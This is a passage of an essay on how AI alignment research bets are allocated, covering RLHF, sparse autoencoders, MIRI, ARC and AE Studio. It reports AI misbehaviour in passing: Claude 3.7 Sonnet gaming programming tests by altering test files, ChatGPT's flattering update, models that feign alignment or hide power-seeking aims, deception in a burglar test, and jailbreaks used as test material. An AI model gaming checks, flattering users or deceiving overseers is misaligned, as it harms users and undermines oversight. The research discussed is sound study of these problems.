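This puzzled Shah, because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah pictures the chance of a good outcome as an S-shaped curve. At the flat ends, the outcome is nearly settled and small improvements change little, while in the steep middle, many modest improvements should each raise the odds. Someone who thinks engineering achieves almost nothing should therefore expect almost certain disaster or almost certain success. Shah allowed for exceptions, such as when people can't tell which changes are improvements. Ngo's doubts about RLHF suggest this exception may apply, since he does not trust anyone's calculation of whether it helped.

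Neither of them offered data. Ngo's examples include only people whose curiosity produced results, not those whose curiosity led nowhere. Shah's claim about progress depends on what one counts as a small step, and he noted that "engineering", as they were using the word, covers much of what most people would call science. Wei Dai, another longtime participant in these debates, worried that a researcher who follows open-ended curiosity may do harm, because such curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that now frightens people. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to chase measurable scores, though he conceded that it is easy to tell history to fit one's theory.

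*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 essay, applies the worry about scores to interpretability itself. It argues that if resource-intensive work on a network's insides has to compete on the same task with simply reading what the model writes, interpretability work will survive only if it scores well, whether or not it produced understanding. The problem is the same as in the Alice and Bob example, with research projects in place of people. But a team that drops the shared task must find some other way to tell whether it has understood anything, and Google DeepMind's researchers changed course partly because they had found it so easy to fool themselves.

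### What ambition costs

In a short May 2026 post in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wished that the typical AI safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems, and complained that jobs and funding discourage this. He thanked those who had tried and failed, even those whose failure had seemed obvious to others from the start.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he could not tell whether he agreed without knowing which work Braun meant. He was glad that people had tried the theoretical programme at the Alignment Research Center. But he thought that interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because its researchers could have been doing something else. He also thought that its air of ambition had made the research worse. He would have preferred its researchers to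 move to practical work earlier, or to be much more careful in claiming progress on their grand aims. He could not think of any ambitious direction he wanted the field to encourage more.

Braun's examples were parts of interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations, and Steven Byrnes's work on AI that resembles the brain. Shlegeris was glad that Byrnes was doing his work, but was not enthusiastic about more deep learning theory or agent foundations. Braun guessed that they disagreed about how much more an ambitious project is worth, on average, than a modest one. The charge about interpretability is a serious challenge to the case for new directions, because interpretability was once an ambitious bet that drew many talented people. If Shlegeris is right, the field has already overrated a bold idea. But his judgement depends on what those people would otherwise have done,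 which is as hard to establish here as it was for RLHF.

Braun and Shlegeris agreed that the job market rewards less ambitious safety work. Braun estimated that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much by doing such work at an AI company. Braun also thought that funders struggle to judge projects without short-term milestones, as they probably would in any field, but Shlegeris did not think that grants were biased against ambition. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, said it had made around $40 million of grants in the past year to mathematical work aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. The grantmaker did not think this settled the question, and said that Coefficient Giving wanted to spend more.

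Coefficient Giving has granted Resolution $160M, which makes it hard to maintain that big funders will not support ambitious alignment work. They may still favour some kinds of it over others. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* also mentions salaries well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though without the shares that leading AI companies offer. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo has criticised Resolution over its commitment to free inquiry and now thinks less of it as a place for open-ended thinking about alignment.

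In another reply to Braun, the writer questioned whether ambition is the right thing to encourage, arguing that people who try to be more ambitious often do worse research because they ignore interesting questions they don't yet know how to scale up. The writer preferred to encourage creative and beautiful work, and expected it to uncover more in the long run.

### Good as well as neglected

Anyone who wants to move researchers into a neglected direction has to show that it is good as well as neglected. A promising hard problem and a hopeless one look much the same from outside, since both have few researchers and few results, and Alice would leave either for the same reason.

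A good research direction is more worth pursuing if it is neglected. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organise ILIAD, the conference of theorists whom Wentworth holds up as a model. He believes mathematical work on alignment is neglected, tractable and important, but he called Wentworth's dismissal of everyone else unfair, and he thinks theory may well come too late while practical methods succeed. A supporter of theory replied that practical work is valuable too, but that an additional researcher would contribute more by working on theory, which is true only if that researcher could make some progress.

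Wentworth has suggested judging the importance of a piece of work by whether it will still be relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem, when several other things will have changed in ways that nobody can predict. A method that depends on the details of today's chatbots would probably fail this test, while a correct theory of what goals are might pass. But a direction can pass even if nobody can make progress on it.

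Adam Shai, who has his own disagreements with the mainstream, thinks dissenters bear the burden of showing evidence of progress. He thinks they should turn their ideas into an experiment or a model, partly to persuade others and partly because this is one of the main ways to find out that they have been fooling themselves. Some directions can meet that standard much sooner than others. Another participant in the debate over Wentworth's essay pointed out that Darwin and Einstein went years without publishable results on their main questions. A funder who insisted on early results would have stopped funding both of them, but also many people whose ideas were wrong.

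## The case for a deliberate spread of bets

A funder who cannot tell which of several research directions is sound can support several. Some people think the field should do this deliberately, because nobody knows which assumptions about future AI are right. The leading agenda may still deserve the most support, but some should go to work that would matter if that agenda rests on a mistake.

### Covering the assumptions

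In 2017 Krakovna sorted safety research by four assumptions behind it. One concerns how closely future AI will resemble present AI, and the other three concern how to approach a problem. Safety researchers in industry tended to assume more resemblance than the theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did.

Researchers disagree about how abstract a solution should be. To give an AI good values, some would write down ethical rules, while others would design a process for the AI to work out what people value. Krakovna thought one system could use both. Its designers might specify an obvious preference, such as breathable air, and leave vague concepts like harm to a more abstract method. Air pollution is also a form of harm, so the two methods would overlap and give some protection.

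Researchers also disagree about whether to define a concept directly or have the AI learn it from data. For example, it is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but an AI system learned to do one from human feedback. The last assumption is about whether a future AI will be a single system trained as a whole or many separately trained parts, some of which could keep others in check. Krakovna noted that most of the safety work on modular systems came from one researcher, Eric Drexler.

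Krakovna also used her test, whether an agenda covers a reasonable assumption that the others leave out, to find gaps. She wanted more experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. She also wanted research on the safety of less popular kinds of AI, such as those built with evolution strategies, which improve a system through random variation and selection. By 2025 reward hacking was a practical problem, as models cheated on programming tests, while evolution strategies had not become the main way to train leading models. Nobody could have been sure of either outcome in 2017, which is a reason to have studied both.

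But the test doesn't tell a funder how much to spend on each gap, and somebody still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. If being different were enough, the field would fill up with odd ideas that nobody had thought through. Krakovna suggested that grantmakers first filter proposals for quality, then perhaps hold a lottery among those that passed.

### Betting on how hard the problem is

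One can also spread bets over how hard alignment will turn out to be. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three kinds of scenario. In the optimistic ones, it is largely enough to use existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

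Anthropic gave no probabilities. It aimed mostly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research would change the outcome most, a focus that Shah's S-shaped curve also supports. If the problem was moderately easy, refining methods like Constitutional AI could achieve a lot. If it was moderately hard, the best hope might be to reverse-engineer neural networks, which the company called "a big, risky bet". If it was close to impossible, the most useful result would be strong evidence that safety methods fail, so that the world could stop in time.

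Some work is useful in all three cases. A reliable test for deception would confirm that a safe model is safe, expose faults while people can still fix them, and support the argument for halting if they can't.

The worst scenario can look like the best one. Anthropic warned that the signs might be good until very powerful AI exists. If a funder moved researchers away from the pessimistic scenarios each time a new model passed its tests, it would be giving up protection because of results that one would expect in either scenario. Anthropic bet on interpretability partly for this reason. It thought other methods could hardly ever distinguish an aligned model from one that was playing along, even with very hard tests.

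The essay was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, and at least some of the company's researchers still reason this way. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document he wrote for colleagues at Anthropic. His scale of difficulty runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to settling P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned, but he thinks the problem could still be as hard as Apollo, because the hard part begins when people can no longer check what models do, and they still can today.

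Hubinger's estimates show how evidence can shift a spread of bets. At the start of 2024, he saw a 5 to 10% chance that training ever larger models to predict text would by itself lead to catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, he had lowered this to between 1 and 5%, because models had grown much larger without going wrong in that way. He had also seen a 20 to 25% chance that practice at long tasks, such as running a business, would teach models to seek power and hide their aims. This is still his greatest concern. Companies had done little training of that kind by late 2025, so he had little evidence either way.

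### Resolution's bets under one roof

Anthropic's bets covered many levels of difficulty but relied mostly on experiments. Resolution, originally called Sequent, wants to add theory by finding principled reasons to expect that a model that behaves well where people can check it will also behave well where they can't. Resolution calls most of the AI companies' methods "essentially reactive", meaning they work but give little insight into when they will fail.

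One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare once it has run for long enough on enough data. Theorists have guarantees like this for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution plans instead to prove theorems that make certain assumptions about training, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. The theorems would not strictly apply, but Resolution hopes they would still justify some confidence.

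Resolution's launch plan lists five areas of interest:

- scalable oversight, including debate
- learning theory, on how networks learn and what they do in new situations
- heuristic arguments, which include ways to estimate how often a model will do something very rare
- game theory, which in this plan includes agent foundations
- personas, on whether a few underlying traits explain much of a model's behaviour

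Resolution knows of no approach that is very likely to succeed alone. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff in separate divisions within two years. Each division's director will have substantial freedom to choose problems, hire people and set the team's culture. The directors will report to Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute.

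Resolution's main reason for putting the divisions in one organisation is that each may need the others. For example, game theory might show that honest arguments win a debate between two AIs if both play perfectly, but that is no use if real training never produces such players, and finding out would take learning theory. Separate organisations could also share ideas, but more slowly. If they do so every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have shared ideas about six times.

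In July 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of the total, $108 million is firm, including a small budget for grants to other groups. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

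A very large sum for a spread of bets went to one organisation with one research chief and one funder. The directors' independence protects against a single bad idea about alignment, but all the bets would suffer if Resolution hired badly or Coefficient Giving lost interest.

### Have the labs made too few bets?

Resolution's founders could have joined an AI company, which would have given them easier access to the best models. They stayed outside partly because "we might need to yell" if they find only evidence that alignment is very hard, and that would be easier from outside. They also believe most safety research at the labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. A theorist might join a lab after being promised freedom and still end up on urgent work for the next model. Resolution admits it could drift the same way.

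Resolution gives no figures for this charge. Hubinger's post allows a partial check, because it lists nine research directions that he thinks the hard parts of alignment require, including interpretability, scalable oversight, and control (making it difficult for a misaligned model to do damage). Nine is not obviously too few, but none of them is mainly mathematical, and four rely on experiments with models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If such models turn out to be poor stand-ins for a model that becomes misaligned by accident, all four directions lose much of their value. This is one researcher's list and doesn't show where Anthropic's staff spend their time. But it suggests that the charge is stronger when judged by how many different assumptions the research relies on than by how many projects there are.

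No lab seems to have answered the charge directly. In his newsletter, Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, repeated Resolution's criticism of the labs without disputing it. He welcomed an organisation independent enough to raise the alarm if a lab does something dangerous.

The nearest thing to a defence is OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, though it was not written as a reply. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. It argued that labs are well placed to do research that needs leading models and a lot of computing power. It wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work, which would matter if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. On this view, a lab can pursue a narrow range of research as long as others cover the rest.

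Unlike Resolution, the Alignment Project spreads its bets across separate projects around the world, on subjects from cryptography to cognitive science. It typically gives each one £50,000 to £1 million. Those teams are less likely than Resolution's divisions to succeed or fail together, but they are also less likely to fill the gaps in each other's work. Several of Resolution's founders came from the government team that ran the fund, so they have now tried both arrangements.

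Some people at the labs have a reason to favor a narrower set of approaches. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak doubted that approaches that show no sign of working on current models would succeed on future ones, because he expected future AI to be largely a scaled-up version of today's. This is Krakovna's assumption of similarity. If Barak is right, much of the money spent on a wide spread of approaches will have been unnecessary insurance.

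A lab's success could be a reason for outsiders to work on something different. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a reader who thought alignment was on track told Anthropic's researchers to keep going and suggested that everyone else work on other things. Hubinger agreed that the effort was working for now, but he expected the problem to get harder. If he is right, outsiders could usefully prepare for the harder version.

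### How an agenda differs from a share

If the aim of alignment research is to make catastrophe less likely, the best split of effort is whichever one makes it least likely, even if that means backing a single agenda. People who favour a spread often compare it to an investment portfolio, but steadiness doesn't have the value in alignment that it has for investors. Investors buy many different shares to make their returns steadier, and they will usually give up a little average return for that.

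A spread can still be the better choice because of diminishing returns. Suppose agenda A has a 30% chance of solving the problem with ten researchers and a 20% chance with five, while an unrelated agenda, B, has a 15% chance with five. Splitting the ten evenly then gives a 32% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, slightly better than putting everyone on A. But if agendas need a critical mass, A might have only a 10% chance with five researchers, and B only 7%. The same split would then give about a 16% chance, roughly half that of putting everyone on A.

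Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Research is very hard to do alone, so the first few colleagues probably add more than their share, and later ones less. Some alignment methods may also be useless until nearly complete, which would favour concentrating on the method that best fits the AI that companies are most likely to build.

One argument for spreading bets is that even a small effort produces information, because people learn how promising a research agenda is mostly by working on it. Three people might find out in a year whether an idea is worth assigning thirty people to.

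Another difference from shares favours a spread. Returns on shares add up, whereas the chances of success in some parts of AI safety multiply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a method works and a 20% chance that companies adopt it, so the chance of both is 18%. Making the method certain to work raises this to only 20%, while raising the chance of adoption to 30% brings it to 27%. Even if the method is the most important part of the problem, the next researcher may do more good elsewhere.

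People are also much harder to move than money. A talented interpretability researcher may be a mediocre mathematician, and moving them into mathematical work may lose more than the field gains from better balance. Even with its grant, Resolution can't freely choose its mix of bets, which will depend on which research directors agree to join. It acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that hiring them may leave other groups short. It does not plan to train beginners who need a lot of mentoring, so it adds bets to the field but few new people to work on them.

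Bets that look different may also fail together. All five of Resolution's areas are mainly about how to make an AI safe, or how to tell whether it is. A reader commenting on Resolution's *Sequent* recommended adding research on what a very powerful AI should aim at, because the answer affects everything else. Resolution is also counting on AI to speed up its work in every area, so all five would suffer if that help failed. How much these links should change the split depends on their strength, which is hard to judge before anything has failed.

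For years, much alignment research focused on reinforcement learning, which many people expected to lead to powerful AI. Then models trained mainly to predict text made rapid progress, and relatively few safety researchers had been studying them. A wider spread of research would have helped, but abandoning reinforcement learning would also have been a mistake, because companies later returned to it to improve those same models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers or changing the test files. Jesse Hoogland, who later co-founded Resolution, commented that "RL is becoming important again" and that people should expect its old failures to come back.

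### Different projects and different worldviews

By 2026 AI safety was receiving much more money, and some people made a broader case for diverse bets. They argued that as money goes from scarce to plentiful, the main danger shifts from funding the wrong things to missing good work because it doesn't fit the way funders judge proposals. Bets are uncorrelated only if the people behind them also differ about what counts as evidence and what alignment is.

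Most technical work treats an AI as a tool that people must control, which leads to monitoring and formal checks. Someone who thinks of people and AI as having a relationship might instead try to train the AI to have a lasting concern for people, so that it would not consider harming them. Someone who thinks the main question is who decides what AI is for might work on strengthening democracy.

Projects like these can be hard to justify in advance. In one experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. A model trained on the resulting principles was as capable as one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff, and it showed less bias. The organisers could not have told a funder beforehand which principles people would choose or how the model would turn out.

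This goes further than Krakovna's test, and it is a fair warning that people with the same training may overlook the same things. But it is harder to apply. A funder can ask whether a project assumes future AI will resemble today's, but it is much harder to tell whether a new worldview leads to different research or only describes the same research differently. Hubinger's list already includes both control and an effort to give models a stable, good character, though the two fit quite different ideas of what an AI is.

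## How earlier alignment bets turned out

One direction in alignment research that looked odd when it began is now routine. Others took up years of work before their supporters gave up on them, and it is still unclear how a few will turn out.

### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF began as a novel bet. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. Others had already trained machines on human ratings, but on much simpler tasks. Doing the same with deep learning was too expensive, because a system may need thousands of hours of practice and someone would have to be paid to watch all of it.

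Their answer was the reward model described earlier, which stands in for the person. Here people compared two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each a second or two long. The reward model scored each moment, added up the scores in each clip, and turned the totals, A and B, into a prediction:

P(person prefers the first clip) = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

If the first clip scores 2 and the second scores 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is about 73%. Because the system learned from these scores, people had to judge less than 1% of what it did.

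With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on Atari were mixed. The method beat a standard algorithm at a driving game, because people rewarded any progress toward overtaking, but with human feedback it never got past the first level of Q*bert. The method could also teach things nobody knew how to score. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, $36 in labour.

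The method still has a weakness that appeared in the same experiments. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helped prevent this.

Over the next few years, researchers applied the method to language models, first for writing style and summaries, then for following instructions of all kinds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank answers from the model. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then used the rankings for RLHF. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters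 (the adjustable numbers in a network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

This result matters to the argument between Ngo and Christiano over how much RLHF added. The InstructGPT paper compares its model with a larger one, plain GPT-3, which had trained on neither the written answers nor the rankings, so some of InstructGPT's advantage must have come from imitation. *What just happened?* mistakenly describes the larger model as one that had learned by imitating good answers. The InstructGPT paper also partly answers Barnes's worry that the raters were judging a model trained to please them, because raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

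### Why companies adopted RLHF

RLHF took much less compute than training the original model. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 needed to train GPT-3, the model it was built on.

RLHF also did little damage to the model's other abilities. At first InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing some pretraining into the RLHF. They wanted to keep the loss small so that companies would not skip RLHF.

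ChatGPT followed in late 2022. According to *What just happened?*, it grew partly out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project to let a model browse the internet, and one researcher from the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". The method had gone from Atari games to a mass product in about five years. The charge that the method sped up AI dates from that success.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were improving current systems and so were not directly facing problems that arise only with superhuman ones. Their raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it was supposed to stick to the text provided, but when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and suggested several reasons. It was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful but much more toxic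 when told to be toxic, since a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following bad ones.

More recent models have had subtler failures. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off, but Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* recounts that the problem became clear only when users reported it. Any method that rewards what people like risks encouraging flattery. Companies still train on human preferences in 2026. RLHF has made current models useful and fairly obedient, but it is still unknown how well it works when raters can't judge the answers.

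### The promise of sparse autoencoders

A single unit inside a neural network often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the network stores more concepts than it has units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network meant to separate those concepts.

Let x be the list of numbers that records a network's activity at one point as it reads a word. The SAE turns x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. It then tries to rebuild x by adding up fixed patterns, d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by the matching entry in f:

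x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. In one common version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first part measures the error in the rebuilt activity, and the second penalises the SAE for using many patterns at once. A larger λ gives fewer active patterns and usually makes the rebuilt activity less accurate. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a given entry and try to work out what it stands for. They might find that it responds to question marks.

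After Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became one of the most popular topics in interpretability. SAEs didn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, and if the method had worked well enough, researchers could have read any activity in any model as a short list of concepts. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them.

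Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE against, so researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt the model's internal activity with a given number of active patterns. New designs kept improving on this measure, but Google DeepMind's team later said it didn't know how to interpret the gains. Although a perfect copy would have been very useful, it was unclear what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. The team doesn't feel that it learned much in the first six months after Anthropic's paper about whether SAEs would fulfil their promise.

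### A practical test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful user requests from a model's internal activity.

Researchers had good reason to expect sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do well. The usual detector, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with the weights learned from labelled examples. It can easily pick up coincidental patterns in those examples. A detector that used only a few meaningful SAE features should not rely on those patterns, and so should work better on unfamiliar requests.

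To make the task hard, the researchers disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on a similar number from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless framings that were not in the training data.

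Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector based on a single SAE entry could not fit even the training examples. A detector based on about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar set, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that used the SAE's rebuilt copy of the activity also did worse, which suggests that the SAE was discarding relevant information.

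SAEs did help in one way. The researchers used them to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. They fixed this and similar flaws before the main comparison. The fixes slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned to rely on those flaws.

One task can't show how useful a general tool is, and the researchers were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won. They put more weight on the overall pattern. Other groups had reported disappointing results on other tasks, and clear wins over simpler methods were rare and mostly came from rather contrived settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting flaws in datasets, which had looked like one of the strengths of SAEs.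 In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same group described its findings as "substantially more negative" than those in a version it had posted a few months earlier, and warned that an SAE that reproduces a network's activity more accurately may not be more useful.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspected that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and their team moved most of its own effort elsewhere. It kept SAEs for cases where researchers don't know what they are looking for, because an SAE can reveal unexpected things, such as signs that a model is planning ahead or that it recognises which people and places it knows facts about. The team thinks researchers who are looking for something specific will do better to collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

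By the end of 2025 the team had given up the wider hope of reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to the proxy tasks described earlier. SAEs still made errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a network to see what it did, other parts sometimes compensated, which hid its role. The team did not want everyone to stop pursuing full reverse-engineering, which it called "one bet among several", but it wanted to judge that work by what it made possible.

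Others are more hopeful, including Eric Ho of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Ho argued in 2025 that it would be odd to give up now. He reasoned that biologists have learned a great deal from imperfect measurements, and neural networks are easier to study because researchers can observe every number in them and repeat an experiment as often as they like. He guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time. Researchers were also trying alternatives to SAEs, such as splitting up a network's fixed weights instead of its changing activity. Ho has a commercial interest in this work continuing, but he admits that success is not guaranteed.

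The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because interpretability can have too few researchers overall and still have had too many working on SAEs. The negative results are direct evidence against SAEs but only indirect evidence against the goal of fully understanding networks. They also show that finding thousands of recognisable patterns inside a network is weak evidence that anyone can use them.

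### MIRI's attempt to replace machine learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose theoretical work Krakovna defended, made a more radical bet. It had concentrated on agent foundations since 2013, but in 2017 it shifted its main effort to a separate project that required much more engineering. MIRI hoped to find a way to build AI without gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train today's networks. The resulting systems were supposed to think in ways that people could follow.

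MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) asked software engineers to join and explained why the organisation would no longer share its research by default. At the end of 2019, MIRI thought it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

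Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. MIRI stopped the project partly because of time. Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but that covered the whole organisation, including moving staff during the pandemic, so the project itself cost less.

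MIRI's mathematical work did not fail along with that bet. In the same year, MIRI researchers published work on how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered, and on how to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Both lines of work are still a long way from a method for training a safe model.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the response to ChatGPT had convinced it that politicians and the public were more willing to listen than it had thought. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the shift because she thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run. She wanted more experiments and more technical work that regulators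 could use.

The bet failed, but it may not have been a mistake. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, called it "absolutely the right bet" even though it had produced essentially nothing. (The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but seems to have meant the same one.) That position is coherent, since a bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. But outsiders can't check it, because MIRI kept most of the work private. The secrecy also made the failure less useful, because someone with a similar idea today can't tell which parts MIRI tried or why they didn't work.

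### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, made a theoretical bet that is still unresolved. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a billion uses. A million tests will almost certainly miss it, and the network is probably too large for a strict mathematical proof about its behavior. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed looking for something between testing and proof, which they called a heuristic argument.

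A heuristic argument estimates a probability by assuming that events are unrelated, then revises the estimate when someone finds a link between them. If a disaster requires two internal safeguards to fail, and each fails on 20% of inputs, the first estimate is that both fail on 4%. The estimate rises toward 20% if someone discovers that the same unusual word disables both. ARC hopes to do this automatically for every part of a network, to estimate the chance of behaviour that nobody has seen.

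In 2024, ARC researchers Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a related problem in small language models. Their paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways to estimate how often a model would produce a rare word. One searched for inputs that made the word more likely, while the other extrapolated from the model's internal activity, which was closer to ARC's aim. Both gave better estimates than running the model on random inputs, but the search did better.

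In 2025 ARC settled on a more specific goal of predicting a network's average behaviour from its structure more accurately than running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. It also began to work on extremely small networks, and in January 2026 it released a collection of them called AlgZoo. Some of them only find the second-largest number in a list. The largest of these that ARC believed it fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC still did not fully understand one with 432 parameters, despite putting a lot of work into it.

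These numbers are discouraging compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. But ARC wants a much more complete explanation than most interpretability researchers do, and a theory that worked on small networks might scale to large ones, unlike understanding networks by hand. Resolution made heuristic arguments one of its five areas. After more than three years, ARC has a clearer question and a way to tell whether it is making progress, but no tool that a developer could use.

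### Trying to produce new agendas

In 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up, ran Refine, an incubator meant to produce alignment researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that newcomers with unusual ideas had trouble getting feedback and wrongly believed that they needed to master mathematics, philosophy and machine learning first.

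Five people took part in Refine. Adam Shimi, who ran the programme, scored it zero out of five on that aim in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not very different from existing ones. A third was still working on an agenda, a fourth had moved toward building up the field, and the fifth wanted to learn more before doing research.

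Shimi thought the trouble had started with recruitment. Conjecture advertised on websites and chat groups that people in alignment already read, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought the programme should have taught participants the difficulties of alignment sooner and criticised their ideas more forcefully. All five participants said they would highly recommend it, and together they published about 25 posts. But Shimi had come to doubt the programme's aim, because training people to find new directions leaves someone else to work out what needs doing. Conjecture planned no second cohort.

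Zero out of five is weak evidence that such programmes can't work. If each participant had a one in ten chance of developing a radically new agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. A fair test would need several groups and more time.

AE Studio looked for neglected ideas instead of unusual people. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's review, estimates that the company has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff on this work. They look for methods that make a model both better aligned and more capable, which would be a negative alignment tax.

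The company's best-known result concerns self-other overlap. Researchers train a model so that its internal activity is similar when it reads a sentence about itself and the same sentence about someone else. They hope that a model that distinguishes less between itself and others will be less likely to deceive. In the main test, the model is told that a man called Bob wants to steal one of its possessions. One room holds something cheap and another something expensive, and Bob asks which room to go to. Sending him to the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

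In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), AE Studio reported that self-other overlap training made models less likely to deceive a character in a test scenario. The rate of deception fell from 73.6% to 17.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters, from 100% to 9.3% for one with 27 billion, and from 100% to 2.7% for one with 78 billion. The training had little effect on the models' general abilities.

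These are large effects from a method that takes few resources, but the test is narrow. Many people would think it fine to mislead a burglar, so a model that tells him where the valuables are is not obviously better aligned. It may have learned to name the more valuable room without any change in how it would treat people in other situations. The figures also come from the people who developed the method. A stronger test would have another group try the method on models with a hidden reason to deceive.

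### How early anyone could have known

A funder can't use these cases to estimate how often novel bets succeed. There are only a handful, and they are well known because they succeeded or failed conspicuously. RLHF is on the list because it became important, while other ideas from 2017 that led nowhere have been forgotten. Most of the verdicts come from people who did the work, some of whom have since moved to work they prefer. Even RLHF, the clearest success, has succeeded only on current models.

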